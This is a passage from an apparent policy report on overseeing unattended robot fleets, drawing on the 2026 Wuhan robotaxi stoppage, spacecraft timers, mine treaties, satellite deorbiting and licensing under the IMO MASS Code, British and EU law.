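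The police initially blamed a system failure. According to the column, the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered their "minimal risk strategy", and they stopped where they were. The first passenger's conversation with customer service fits this explanation, but Baidu has not confirmed it. On 2 April a city transport official promised that the authorities would publish their findings. FintecDaily reported in early September that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed.

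If the column is right, each car did what its designers intended, but the design was unsuitable for a ring road. In San Francisco the cars had waited for overworked staff to respond, whereas in Wuhan the link seems to have failed. If every car is designed to stop when the link fails, the link becomes a common cause of failure for the whole fleet. Passengers also had trouble getting through, which suggests that emergency calls should not depend on the same servers as the cars, although nobody has established that they did in Wuhan.

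### China's response

Baidu suspended its service across Wuhan on 1 April. The national government then stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves within their operating limits without needing a person to take over. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources, says that companies could not add robotaxis, start new trials or expand to new cities. Three government agencies met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their own safety arrangements.

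The freeze covered the whole industry, although only Baidu's cars had stopped. Rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept running the cars they already had. In the exposure sum, the government capped the number of robots while it looked for the fault. The cap was a reasonable response to an unexplained failure, because other fleets might have the same weakness, but it did not reduce the risk from cars already on the road.

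The review ended in late June. In July officials began to issue permits again, gradually and only in some cities, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). One of the first went to the self-driving company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. In Wuhan, residents had photographed Apollo Go cars on the streets since early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August people could order rides again in three districts, but customers in one of them, Caidian, waited a long time without getting a car.

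On 18 August, Apollo Go updated its risk notice for passengers. It now lists network failure and loss of communication among the known risks, and treats ordering a ride as accepting them. The notice can't cover drivers who come up behind a stalled car, because they haven't agreed to it.

#### The national standard

China was already drafting a mandatory safety standard before the stoppage. The February 2026 draft included a rule for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car must carry out a minimal risk strategy, which can include moving out of the way of traffic before stopping, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026).

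A near-final draft followed on 17 June, with one week for comments, as Lexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) records. The 凤凰网 column reports that this draft directly addressed the problem suspected in Wuhan by requiring the car to handle unstable communications or failed remote assistance with its own onboard systems, rather than leave the situation to remote staff.

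Regulators approved the final standard on 30 July as GB 44721-2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the ministry's notice in 内蒙古新闻网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). TechNode's *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public* (2026) adds that the text covers remote assistance and replaces a recommended standard from 2024. The ministry's notice mentions requirements for when and how a car carries out a minimal risk strategy, but not the June draft's clause on failed remote assistance, so it is unclear from the notice whether the final standard kept that clause.

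Another requirement may have a similar effect. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* reports that a car must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, and such a driver would not stop in the lane of a ring road because their phone lost its signal. But the rule will work only if testers cut the car's link, preferably on many cars at once. Third-party laboratories will test the vehicles on tracks, on roads and in simulation, but testing one car at a time could miss what happens when 100 cars try to pull over together.

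### Permission that expires

An operator can't send a stop order to a robot it can't reach, but it can give each robot permission to spray that lasts only a few days and renew it at each contact. If the operator finds a fault, it stops renewing the permission, and every robot stops spraying when its permission expires. This also works if someone steals a robot or the operator goes out of business.

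The drawback is that robots sometimes lapse by accident. Suppose each robot has an 80% chance of making contact on any given day and its permission lasts three days. The chance that it fails on all three days is

**0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008**

So if the failures are independent, 0.8% of robots lapse by accident in a given three-day window. The table compares other limits, using the earlier example in which the 40 robots destroy 120 orchids a day by mistake.

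| Permission lasts | Chance of a lapse in one such period | Accidental lapses per robot per year | Orchids the fleet could still destroy after its last contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20% | 58 | 120 |
| 2 days | 4% | 12 | 240 |
| 3 days | 0.8% | 2.3 | 360 |
| 7 days | About 0.001% | 0.004 | 840 |

With a three-day limit, the whole fleet has about 93 accidental lapses a year. Most end within a day or so, when the robot next makes contact, and the robots lose only 0.8% of their working time. Extending the limit to a week would nearly eliminate these lapses but more than double the possible damage.

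The assumption that failures are independent matters more than the exact limit. If all 40 robots use one satellite dish and the dish causes all the failures, the chance of a stop in any three-day window is still 0.8%, but the whole fleet stops together. Sprayers would lose some work, while taxis stopping together in traffic could repeat what happened in Wuhan.

Operators should choose which permissions expire. A taxi might need recently renewed permission to start a new trip, but not to finish one or pull off the road. A satellite might lose permission to move to a new working orbit but keep permission to avoid collisions.

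The robot also needs a reliable clock. If a power failure sets the clock back a year, a permission with three days left will last a year and three days. Clocks can also overflow. NASA lost its Deep Impact spacecraft in August 2013, probably because its software counted time in tenths of a second from the start of 2000 and reached the largest number it could store. A simple countdown timer on separate hardware is safer than a calendar date, provided that restarting the robot does not reset the timer to its full duration.

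If a server automatically renews every permission each night without anyone checking the fleet's work, the robots will stop when the link fails but not when they are spraying the wrong plants. The operator could instead have the server renew permissions only after a reviewer has checked that day's sample of photographs.

### Command-loss timers

Spacecraft engineers have used a similar countdown for decades, called a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever the spacecraft receives a valid command. If the timer runs out, the software treats the silence as a possible fault on board and tries remedies that it would otherwise leave to the ground, such as switching to a spare receiver or restarting the computer. The timer therefore expands what the spacecraft may do on its own, unlike an expiring permission, which restricts a robot.

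A false alarm can do harm. In April 1978 the team running NASA's Voyager 2 probe was busy with its twin, Voyager 1, and neglected to send Voyager 2 a command for a week. The timer ran out and the probe switched to its backup receiver, which had a fault that made the probe hard to reach. When the probe switched back, the main receiver worked for about half an hour and then failed permanently. The team had to wait for the timer to run out again before it could regain contact through the faulty backup, which the probe has used ever since.

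NASA lost contact with another spacecraft, STEREO-B, while testing such a timer. Engineers ran the test because the spacecraft was about to pass behind the Sun, where it would be out of contact for far longer than its three-day limit. Its twin had passed a similar test a few months earlier. On 1 October 2014, STEREO-B restarted as planned after 72 hours without a command. Its motion sensors then seem to have supplied wrong data, and it began to spin. NASA regained contact briefly in 2016 but never recovered the spacecraft.

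Both failures involved equipment that the spacecraft had not been relying on just before the timer ran out. A fleet operator can reduce this risk by regularly testing the fallback state on a few robots while people are nearby to help. If the robots share a hidden fault, testing the whole fleet at once could make them all fail together.

A reset at a fixed time avoids some of these difficulties. In July 2023 controllers sent Voyager 2 a wrong command that turned its antenna away from Earth. The probe's software realigns the antenna several times a year, whether or not it has received a signal from Earth, and the next reset was due on 15 October. Controllers restored contact in August with an unusually strong signal. If that had failed, they would have had to wait only ten more weeks for the reset.

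### The law on mines

For more than a century, lawmakers have required some unattended machines to expire. After the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, naval mines that had drifted away from the fighting kept sinking civilian ships. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 therefore prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose.

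The convention sets no failure rate, provides for no inspections, and applies only if every country fighting in the war has joined it. States that did not yet have suitable mines promised only to convert their existing ones as soon as possible. Mines that stay live after breaking loose are still a problem. In September 2022 a drifting mine, which had probably come off its anchor, exploded against a Romanian minesweeper in the Black Sea.

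Amended Protocol II to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed in 1996, is much more exact. It covers mines on land, and its strictest technical rules apply to anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter from a distance. At most 10% of these mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that permanently deactivates it, for example by draining a battery it needs to work. After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 may still function as a mine.

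Out of 1,000 mines, up to 100 may remain after 30 days, but only one may still work after 120. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup has to work on 99 of those 100. The backup can be very reliable because it depends on a battery going flat, which requires no signal, computer or working motor. A sprayer could use the same principle if its nozzle opened only while a small separate battery had charge, and only a person with a key could replace that battery.

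Self-destruct mechanisms can fail far more often in the field than in tests. The United States scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines during the 1991 Gulf War, before the protocol existed. At the Defense Department's claimed failure rate of one in 10,000, about 12 would have failed to self-destruct. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported finding nearly 2,000 in that sector alone, according to a 2002 report by the US General Accounting Office. Many of those mines may have had flat batteries, which would have stopped them from working as intended but would not have made them safe to handle.

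The protocol relies on states to report on themselves each year, and it allowed them to delay meeting its expiry requirements for up to nine years. More than 150 countries have joined the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines even if they destroy themselves, because a mine can kill a civilian on its first day. Similarly, an expiry date on a robot's permission does not make the robot more accurate before that date, so it can't replace the limits on targets and area that the SIPRI–ICRC report recommends for autonomous weapons.

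### Retiring satellites

A machine that has stopped working can still do damage. In February 2009 a dead Russian satellite, Kosmos 2251, hit a working Iridium communications satellite and created about 2,000 trackable pieces of debris. The long-standing international guideline was for operators to remove their satellites from low orbit within 25 years of the end of a mission. In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission cut this to five years for the satellites it authorises, starting with those launched after 29 September 2024.

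SpaceX told the commission that it had taken 260 Starlink satellites out of orbit between 1 December 2025 and 31 May 2026, SatNews reported in July. Most were early models, launched between 2019 and 2021, that had reached the end of their planned five-year lives or developed battery or data-link problems. SpaceX uses the satellites' own thrusters to lower their orbits until they burn up in the atmosphere.

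At that pace, SpaceX retires about 520 satellites a year. A steady fleet of 10,000 satellites that last five years would have to retire about 2,000 a year, nearly four times as many. If 1% of those failed before they could deorbit, the fleet would leave 20 uncontrolled satellites in orbit every year. Retiring satellites early, while their thrusters still work, lowers that number but shortens their useful lives.

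The choice of orbit matters as much as the thrusters. The Starlink satellite that failed in June 2026 should fall within a year because of atmospheric drag, but a dead satellite at 1,200 km would stay up for centuries. A low orbit therefore provides a backup that works even if everything on the satellite has failed, much as a mine stops working when its battery runs down.

When satellites burn up, their aluminium turns into fine particles of aluminium oxide. Scientists are concerned that these could damage the ozone layer or change how much sunlight the upper atmosphere absorbs. As with the firebreaks, the combined effect matters more than that of any single satellite.

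### Recovering robots from the field

On land, somebody has to find a failed robot before collecting it. If a sprayer moves at 1 m/s and last reported its position an hour before it failed, it could be anywhere within 3.6 km, an area of about 41 square kilometres. If it reported every minute, the radius would be 60 m. A beacon with its own battery helps when the main battery dies. Robots that return to their charger after losing contact are even easier to collect, as long as they can still move.

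Some operators plan to leave their machines behind. The international Argo programme has about 4,000 floats that drift through the oceans and measure temperature and salinity. A float works for several years until its batteries run down. Most are then left to sink to the seabed, because collecting each one by ship would cost too much and burn a lot of fuel. That may be reasonable for a small instrument in a vast ocean, but it would be a poor choice for 40 sprayers with half-full herbicide tanks on a small island, because the tanks will eventually leak.

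Before deployment, the operator should decide which parts it must retrieve. It might leave a robot's steel frame in a swamp if a crew would crush the surrounding nests while removing it, but still send someone to collect the battery and the herbicide.

### Paying for removal when the operator goes bankrupt

Iridium nearly lost its whole fleet. It had 66 satellites in service for telephone calls when it went bankrupt in 1999, and nobody wanted to keep paying to run them. Motorola, which operated the satellites, prepared to send them all down into the atmosphere. New owners bought the network for $25 million at the end of 2000, with a US Defense Department contract to keep it going. OneWeb went bankrupt in March 2020 with 74 satellites in orbit, bound for altitudes of around 1,200 km, and the British government and the Indian company Bharti rescued it. Both fleets were valuable enough to attract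 a buyer, but a fleet of worn-out sprayers probably wouldn't be.

Money for removal therefore has to be set aside before the operator gets into trouble. Suppose it costs $5,000 to fetch each of the 40 sprayers, or $200,000 in total, and the operator sets aside $40,000 a year over a planned life of five years. If the operator goes bankrupt after two years, the $80,000 set aside will pay to remove 16 robots, leaving 24 on the island. A full deposit on the first day avoids this shortfall, but it could keep out small conservation groups because it ties up $200,000. Borrowing that amount at 8% would cost $16,000 a year.

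A bank, an insurer or the government should also hold the money out of the operator's reach, because creditors may otherwise claim it. US mining regulators allowed some coal companies to guarantee the clean-up of their mines with only their own financial strength. Three of the largest went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of such guarantees between them.

A fault that stops the whole fleet may also bankrupt the operator, because it loses its income just when it has to send people out to collect every machine. While the sprayers still work, they can drive to the pier by themselves, and collecting them might cost $500 each, or $20,000 in all. Whoever holds the deposit should therefore have the authority and the access codes to order the robots home as soon as the operator misses a payment.

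## Licensing a fleet and assigning responsibility over its lifetime

The holder of the removal deposit can recall a fleet only if a contract or licence allows it. A licence must also establish who is responsible for the robots while they are working and what has to happen before their software or owner changes. There seems to be no general licence for unattended fleets anywhere, but existing laws cover four kinds of machine that such a fleet might use.

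| | Ships: IMO code | Road vehicles: Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | Satellites: Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty | Mobile machinery: EU Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is responsible** | One human master per ship at any time, backed by a company | The developer for the driving system, a licensed operator for the journeys | The state, which must authorise and supervise private operators | The manufacturer, mainly at the time of sale |
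| **Power to intervene** | Immediate override of the navigation system | The operator oversees journeys, with details left to regulations | Left to national law | A supervisor can stop or start the machine, or move it to safety |
| **Records** | A full record for at least 30 days | Left to regulations and permit conditions | Left to national law | Safety software versions for five years, and safety decisions by self-learning systems for one |
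| **What triggers fresh approval** | Major changes to software or operations, a new shore centre or a new flag | Regulators can change, suspend or withdraw permission | Left to national law | A change that affects safety and that the manufacturer did not plan |

### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) in May 2026. The code covers cargo ships on which software or people ashore do some or all of the work that a crew on board would otherwise do. It took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not binding, so each government decides how far to apply it to ships that fly its flag.

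Under the Code, every ship has a human master who is responsible for its safe operation at all times. The master may work from a remote operations centre ashore, but must be on board if anyone else is. Taken literally, this means two technicians sent to repair an uncrewed ship need a master with them. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, as long as only one is in charge at a time and each has enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking over.

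People must be able to override the navigation system immediately, using simple, independent controls, so that one frozen computer can't disable both. But a master ashore still depends on the radio link, so the Code requires the link to keep its full capacity after any single failure, and the ship to be able to enter a fallback state if the link gets too poor.

The ship's systems must also keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct what people and software did. That is long enough for a collision, which people notice at once, but it may be too short for gradual damage. If the monthly visit to the hypothetical island came two weeks late, on day 44, a 30-day log would no longer cover the software update that made the robots spray orchids.

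#### Shore centres with several ships

A shore centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Each ship also has its own minimum-staffing document, and every flag state involved has to approve a common plan for the centre's watches. If a centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the flag state may have to review the assumptions behind its approval. This is sensible because estimates of how many ships one operator can handle can fail if they assume that ships need help independently and several then need it together.

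Under the Code, staff must also treat an abnormal situation that affects more than one ship as an alarm, and they can pass one ship's alerts to another workstation. The Code sets no maximum number of ships per master, so a flag state that wants a limit would have to put it in the staffing documents.

#### Responsibility without the means to act

Suppose one master ashore is responsible for four ships, and two of them raise alarms at the same moment. The master needs six minutes to understand each problem. One ship is two nautical miles from rocks and moving toward them at 12 knots, so it will reach them in ten minutes. If the master deals with the other ship first, the master will understand the danger only after 12 minutes, two minutes after the ship has run aground. This can happen even if the override works the whole time and everybody knows who is responsible.

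In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Leite Neves da Luz argues that the more precise risk with autonomous ships is that the responsible person will lack the information, time, authority or means to do the job, rather than that nobody will be responsible. He calls this a "capability gap". He finds four conditions for real control in the Code. The master must receive information that makes sense, have time to use it, and have clear lines of authority to the company and the shore centre. Investigators must also be able to reconstruct afterwards whether the master could realistically have intervened.

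Rescue at sea is a good test of his argument. The law of the sea requires states to make masters help people in danger. A master ashore can steer a ship to a life raft, but nobody is on deck to pull the survivors up. The Code therefore calls for rescue equipment that works without a crew, and a safe place on board for survivors. Without these, the master could not fulfil the legal duty to help. Leite Neves da Luz also points out that the Code does not settle civil or criminal liability, so a court would still have to decide whether to blame a master in that position.

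Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, working from a late draft of the Code, sees a contradiction in calling ships autonomous while requiring human oversight. This is partly a matter of wording, because the Code calls a system autonomous if it can choose its own actions under specified conditions, even if a person can watch it and step in. Her objection is stronger for long voyages. The Code requires operators to be ready to take over at all times, so a ship that sailed perfectly for three days without contact would be hard to fit within it.

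She also asks whether an oil spill caused by software would count as pollution under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which defines pollution as something people introduce into the sea. The definition includes pollution that people cause indirectly, which arguably covers a spill from a ship they built and sent out.

#### The trial phase

IMO plans to collect experience with the voluntary Code before it writes a binding one. Governments agreed in May 2026 to hold this "experience-building phase" but expected to develop its framework at their next meeting (IMO, *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*). That meeting was scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026), so as of early December the committee had decided nothing more about the phase. IMO expects to adopt a binding code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into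 force on 1 January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026).

Governments already disagree about how to run the trial phase. Japan proposed a standard feedback form, and One Sea, an industry association, wanted strict deadlines. Some warned against putting the 2030 target ahead of the quality of the rules, and others asked that reporting not be too burdensome. Several delegations pointed out that developing countries have limited technical capacity.

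Leite Neves da Luz wants the trials to do more than count voyages without casualties. He suggests testing handovers between shore centres, poor connections, competing alerts from several ships and attempted overrides under time pressure. Safe voyages alone can be weak evidence that overrides work. If only 20 of 1,000 safe voyages included an attempted override, and all 20 worked, the rule of three shows only that overrides fail less than about 15% of the time.

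### Britain's separate duties for developers and operators

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's responsibilities between two roles. According to an article on Mondaq, the "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. If nobody in the vehicle can be expected to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. One company can fill both roles. The Act leaves much of the detail to regulations, and the government plans to complete the scheme in the second half of 2027.

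The division would help in an incident like the San Francisco blackout. The developer would have to explain why the cars asked for help so often, and the operator why emergency dispatchers spent so long on hold. But some faults involve both. If mud covers a van's camera, the developer should have designed the van to detect it, and the operator should have cleaned the lens before the van left.

Nobody has fully settled who will do the checks that drivers now do by walking around their vehicles. Business Motoring quotes Neil Avent of FleetCheck, a fleet software company, who says that vehicle sensors can hardly detect damaged tyres or wheels. He recommends that people do standard checks every day and deeper ones every week, perhaps while the vehicles charge. His company has a commercial interest in fleet checks, but SlothBot, which only moved along a cable, also needed a weekly inspection.

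Lorry operators already have to hold a goods vehicle licence, so they may need a second licence to run driverless lorries. Many van fleets need no such licence today, so driverless vans could bring their owners under this kind of supervision for the first time.

### Continuing supervision of satellites

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. It requires "authorization and continuing supervision" of private activities but does not specify what supervision involves, so practice varies by country.

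The United States divides the work between several agencies. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches and re-entries, while the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses satellites' use of radio and attaches conditions about debris. In 2018 the start-up Swarm Technologies launched four tiny satellites on an Indian rocket after the FCC had refused permission, partly because they might be too small to track. Swarm paid $900,000 to settle the case. In 2023 the FCC fined Dish Network $150,000 because a satellite had run short of fuel and retired about 120 km above its working orbit instead of the promised 300 km. Such penalties may influence other operators, but they can't bring back satellites already in orbit or move one that lacks fuel.

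Conditions that take effect before the damage is done are more useful. In December 2022 the FCC approved 7,500 of the nearly 30,000 second-generation satellites that SpaceX had requested. It also required SpaceX to stop launching them if its failed satellites would together spend more than 100 years in orbit. SpaceX would reach that limit after about 123 failures if each satellite took 0.81 years to fall, like the one that failed in June 2026, or after 20 if each took five years. The condition works like an action budget for the whole fleet. The FCC approved another 7,500 satellites in January 2026.

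It is less clear which state must supervise a company that has its headquarters in one country, controls its satellites from another and launches them from a third. The treaty assigns the duty to the "appropriate" state, and more than one could plausibly qualify.

### The EU's supervisory function

The EU Machinery Regulation, which will apply from 20 January 2027, covers autonomous mobile machinery such as farm and warehouse robots. Where relevant, these machines must have a "supervisory function" that lets a person receive information and alerts remotely. The person can also stop or start the machine, or move it to a safe position, but only while they can see its movements and working area, directly or through cameras.

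The machine must not operate when the supervisory function is inactive. This rule could be hard to interpret on an island with a poor connection. If "active" means connected, every sprayer must stop whenever the link drops. But the regulation defines supervision as non-continuous, which suggests that brief gaps may be acceptable. An operator should settle this with the authorities before it buys 40 robots.

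The regulation also requires pesticide machines to put the chemical on the target area and limit drift elsewhere. That helps protect an orchid beside a weed, but not one that the software has mistaken for a weed. The manufacturer has to demonstrate safety at the time of sale, when it may not know where the buyer will use the machine. A company can buy 1,000 compliant robots without further approval under the regulation, although the risk of a common-cause failure grows with the size of the fleet.

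### Approval in stages

IMO's Code allows provisional certificates for ships on trial. The flag state limits the period and area of testing, and engineers must first test the individual systems. During the trial, the ship needs extra protection, such as operating in a different mode from the one its designers plan for final use. Before governments adopted the Code, some asked whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue these certificates. Under the final text, the flag state issues them, even though an accident might damage another country's coast.

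A staged licence works best if each stage tests something that the previous one could not. For the hypothetical weed sprayers, a regulator might set these stages:

| Stage | What the robots may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four robots take photographs without spraying | An ecologist finds very few orchids marked as weeds |
| 2 | Four robots spray up to 2,000 plants away from orchid meadows | The slowest plausible harm has had time to appear, and surveys find none |
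| 3 | Twenty robots work on half the island | All 20 stop safely when staff cut the link, and staff can handle their requests for help |
| 4 | Forty robots work on the whole island for three years | The operator applies for renewal with new surveys |

The third stage matters because regulators can learn little about congestion, shared faults or the workload of remote staff from a fleet of four. The licence should also let the regulator move the fleet back a stage. China's permit freeze after the Wuhan stoppage limited new robotaxis, but a staged licence could also have let regulators reduce the number already on the road.

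#### Software updates

Fully reviewing every update would be impractical. The Felixer traps in Sturt National Park received 11 upgrades in 30 months, so if each review had taken three months, the traps would have been under review for the entire trial. Skipping reviews would be worse, because a single faulty update could cause failures across the fleet.

Under the Code, a ship needs an additional survey after major changes, which can include updates that may affect the compatibility, security or stability of its software. The EU regulation requires a new assessment after a change that the manufacturer did not plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to require new protective measures. Whoever makes the change then takes on the manufacturer's duties. A conservation group that retrained its robots to recognise a new weed might therefore legally become their manufacturer.

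Both rules require someone to judge how important a change is. For image recognition, a regulator could base that judgement on a test. Suppose the operator keeps 10,000 photographs, including 500 of orchids, and runs every new version of the software on them. One version makes fewer mistakes overall than the last but marks nine orchids as weeds, up from two. The increase might be due to chance, but it should still trigger a review before the robots use the update.

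#### Changes in the surroundings

A fleet can also become less safe without any change to its software. IMO's Code partly covers this. The flag state may require a new risk assessment if the assumptions behind a ship's approval change and the ship's operating plan changes as a result, but someone still has to notice the change.

A licence could make changes in conditions easier to notice by stating its assumptions as numbers. The island licence might assume at least 2,000 orchids, no more than 20 occupied nests and a working connection on 80% of days. If a survey found only 1,500 orchids, the fleet would return to the second stage until the regulator had reviewed the risk. A satellite licence could include a limit on how often a satellite comes close to another object. A regulator that had set such a limit in 2018 would have had to reconsider its approval long before 2025.

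### Incident reports and independent audits

Regulators need reports of near misses as well as accidents, along with the number of operations. Three blocked overrides are alarming in 20 attempts but may not be in 20,000. Britain's Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes without assigning blame, which may make staff more willing to describe their own mistakes. The Act also makes it a crime for developers and operators to withhold certain safety information or give false information.

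The operator's reports will leave out faults it has missed or hidden, so outsiders should also inspect robots that they choose themselves. If someone has switched off the safety filter on four of 40 robots, inspectors who pick ten at random have a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. An operator that picks the ten could leave out all four.

An auditor also has a conflict of interest when the operator pays it. Flag states often rely on classification societies, private organisations that inspect ships for a fee from the owner. The Italian society RINA had certified the tanker *Erika* before it broke apart off Brittany in 1999, and a French court later convicted RINA over its negligence. A regulator could reduce this conflict by choosing the auditor itself and collecting the fee from the operator.

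### Insurance and changes of ownership

An injured person may find it hard to prove whether the developer, the operator or a repair company caused an accident. Under a 2018 British law, the insurer of a self-driving vehicle pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The insurer can refuse a policyholder's own claim if that person knowingly failed to install a safety-critical update.

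Common-cause failures are harder to insure. In the earlier example of 1,000 robots, independent faults made about ten fail each year, while a shared fault made all 1,000 fail in one year out of 100. If each failure costs $10,000, the damage averages $100,000 a year in both cases. But an insurer covering the shared fault must be able to pay $10 million at once, and a policy with a $1 million limit would cover only a tenth of the damage.

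Damage to wildlife may leave nobody to claim compensation. New EU product liability rules, which cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and can make manufacturers liable for harmful updates. They compensate people for injuries and certain losses, but an orchid on public land has no owner to make a claim. A separate EU law from 2004 can require operators to repair significant damage to protected species and habitats. For some activities, including the use of pesticides, it applies even if the operator was not at fault.

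Under the 1972 Liability Convention, the states that launched a satellite must pay for any damage it causes on the ground, and for damage in orbit if they were at fault. After the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed. Launching states remain liable after a company sells a satellite abroad, so they can be responsible for a satellite they no longer control. France therefore requires official approval before an operator transfers control of a satellite.

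A ship's certificate under the IMO Code lapses if the ship moves to another country's flag, but not if it only changes owners under the same flag. General shipping rules partly fill this gap by requiring a new managing company to have its own safety documents.

When a fleet on land is sold, the seller could remain responsible until the regulator accepts the buyer. The buyer would have to show that it could stop every robot and had received the records of past faults, the nest list and the removal deposit. It would also need a contract for future updates. If the manufacturer had gone out of business, the regulator might grant only a short licence, because nobody could reliably repair a newly discovered flaw.

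### General goals or fixed rules

Regulators can set a goal, such as "the connection must be adequate for safe operation", or prescribe exactly what to do, such as "keep the data for at least 30 days". According to the IMO, the first two parts of the ship code contain prescriptive provisions and the third sets goals.

The main argument for goal-based rules in Kasimatis's *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea* is that autonomy takes many forms, from decision aids for a crew to remotely controlled ships. A rule written for one design could block a safer one. Goals let each operator show that its own arrangement works, and regulators can learn from the results before they set detailed requirements. Kasimatis writes for DNV, a classification society that sells the kind of assurance operators need when governments approve projects case by case.

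Goals can be hard to verify. Britain's Act aims for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles. By the rule of three, a company would need about 600 million miles without a death to show that its vehicles were below even that average rate. A thousand vehicles each driving 50,000 miles a year would take 12 years to cover that distance, and their software would change many times in that period. The company therefore has to rely on less direct evidence, such as simulations and minor collisions, which regulators may judge differently from one another.

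Fixed rules are easier to enforce. An inspector can check in a few minutes whether a log goes back 30 days, even in a country with few specialists in autonomous ships. Companies also know what they have to do, and cannot look for a government that will accept weaker evidence. But a company can keep the required 30-day log while nobody looks for the fault recorded in it, and a fixed number can become outdated long before governments agree to change it.

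For unattended fleets, fixed rules make most sense where every operator needs the same basic protection and inspectors can test it cheaply. Examples are a responsible person, an independent stop control, a minimum period for keeping records and a licence expiry date. Goals are better suited to matters that depend on the site, such as how close a robot may come to a nest. The operator should have to state in advance what evidence would show it had failed to meet the goal.

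### Small fleets on land and at sea

Many unattended fleets fall outside all four laws. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) notes that the ship code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) or more. Governments may apply the Code to smaller vessels, and IMO encourages them to do so where practicable. But the threshold applies to each vessel separately, so a company could run 100 survey boats of 20 gross tonnage each without reaching it. The Code also excludes government ships on non-commercial service, as well as underwater gliders, because they are not surface ships.

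On land, the British Act concerns road vehicles and the EU regulation mainly concerns the sale of machines. An operator of weed sprayers in a nature reserve may need permits for the herbicide, for work near protected species and for access to the land. The Felixer trials needed a similar set of permissions. Each authority examines its own part, so perhaps nobody will ask how many robots share the same software or who can stop them all.

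Full certification could end useful projects, though. If a conservation group has $100,000 to remove weeds and a licence costs $60,000, it may return to spraying by hand or leave the weeds to spread. A threshold for requiring full certification would be fairer if it were based on possible harm rather than size or weight. A regulator could ask how many irreversible actions the fleet can take before a person reviews them, and how much harm would result if all of them were wrong.

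A fleet with a low total could simply register. The operator would name a responsible person, provide a telephone number that someone always answers, keep records, and accept an action budget and an expiry date. If the group's robots could spray at most 200 plants between reviews on an island with 50,000 orchids, even a fault that made them spray only orchids would kill 0.4% of the orchids before the robots stopped. If the group wanted to raise the budget to 20,000 plants, it would have to apply for a full licence, because the same fault could then kill 40% of the orchids before the next review.
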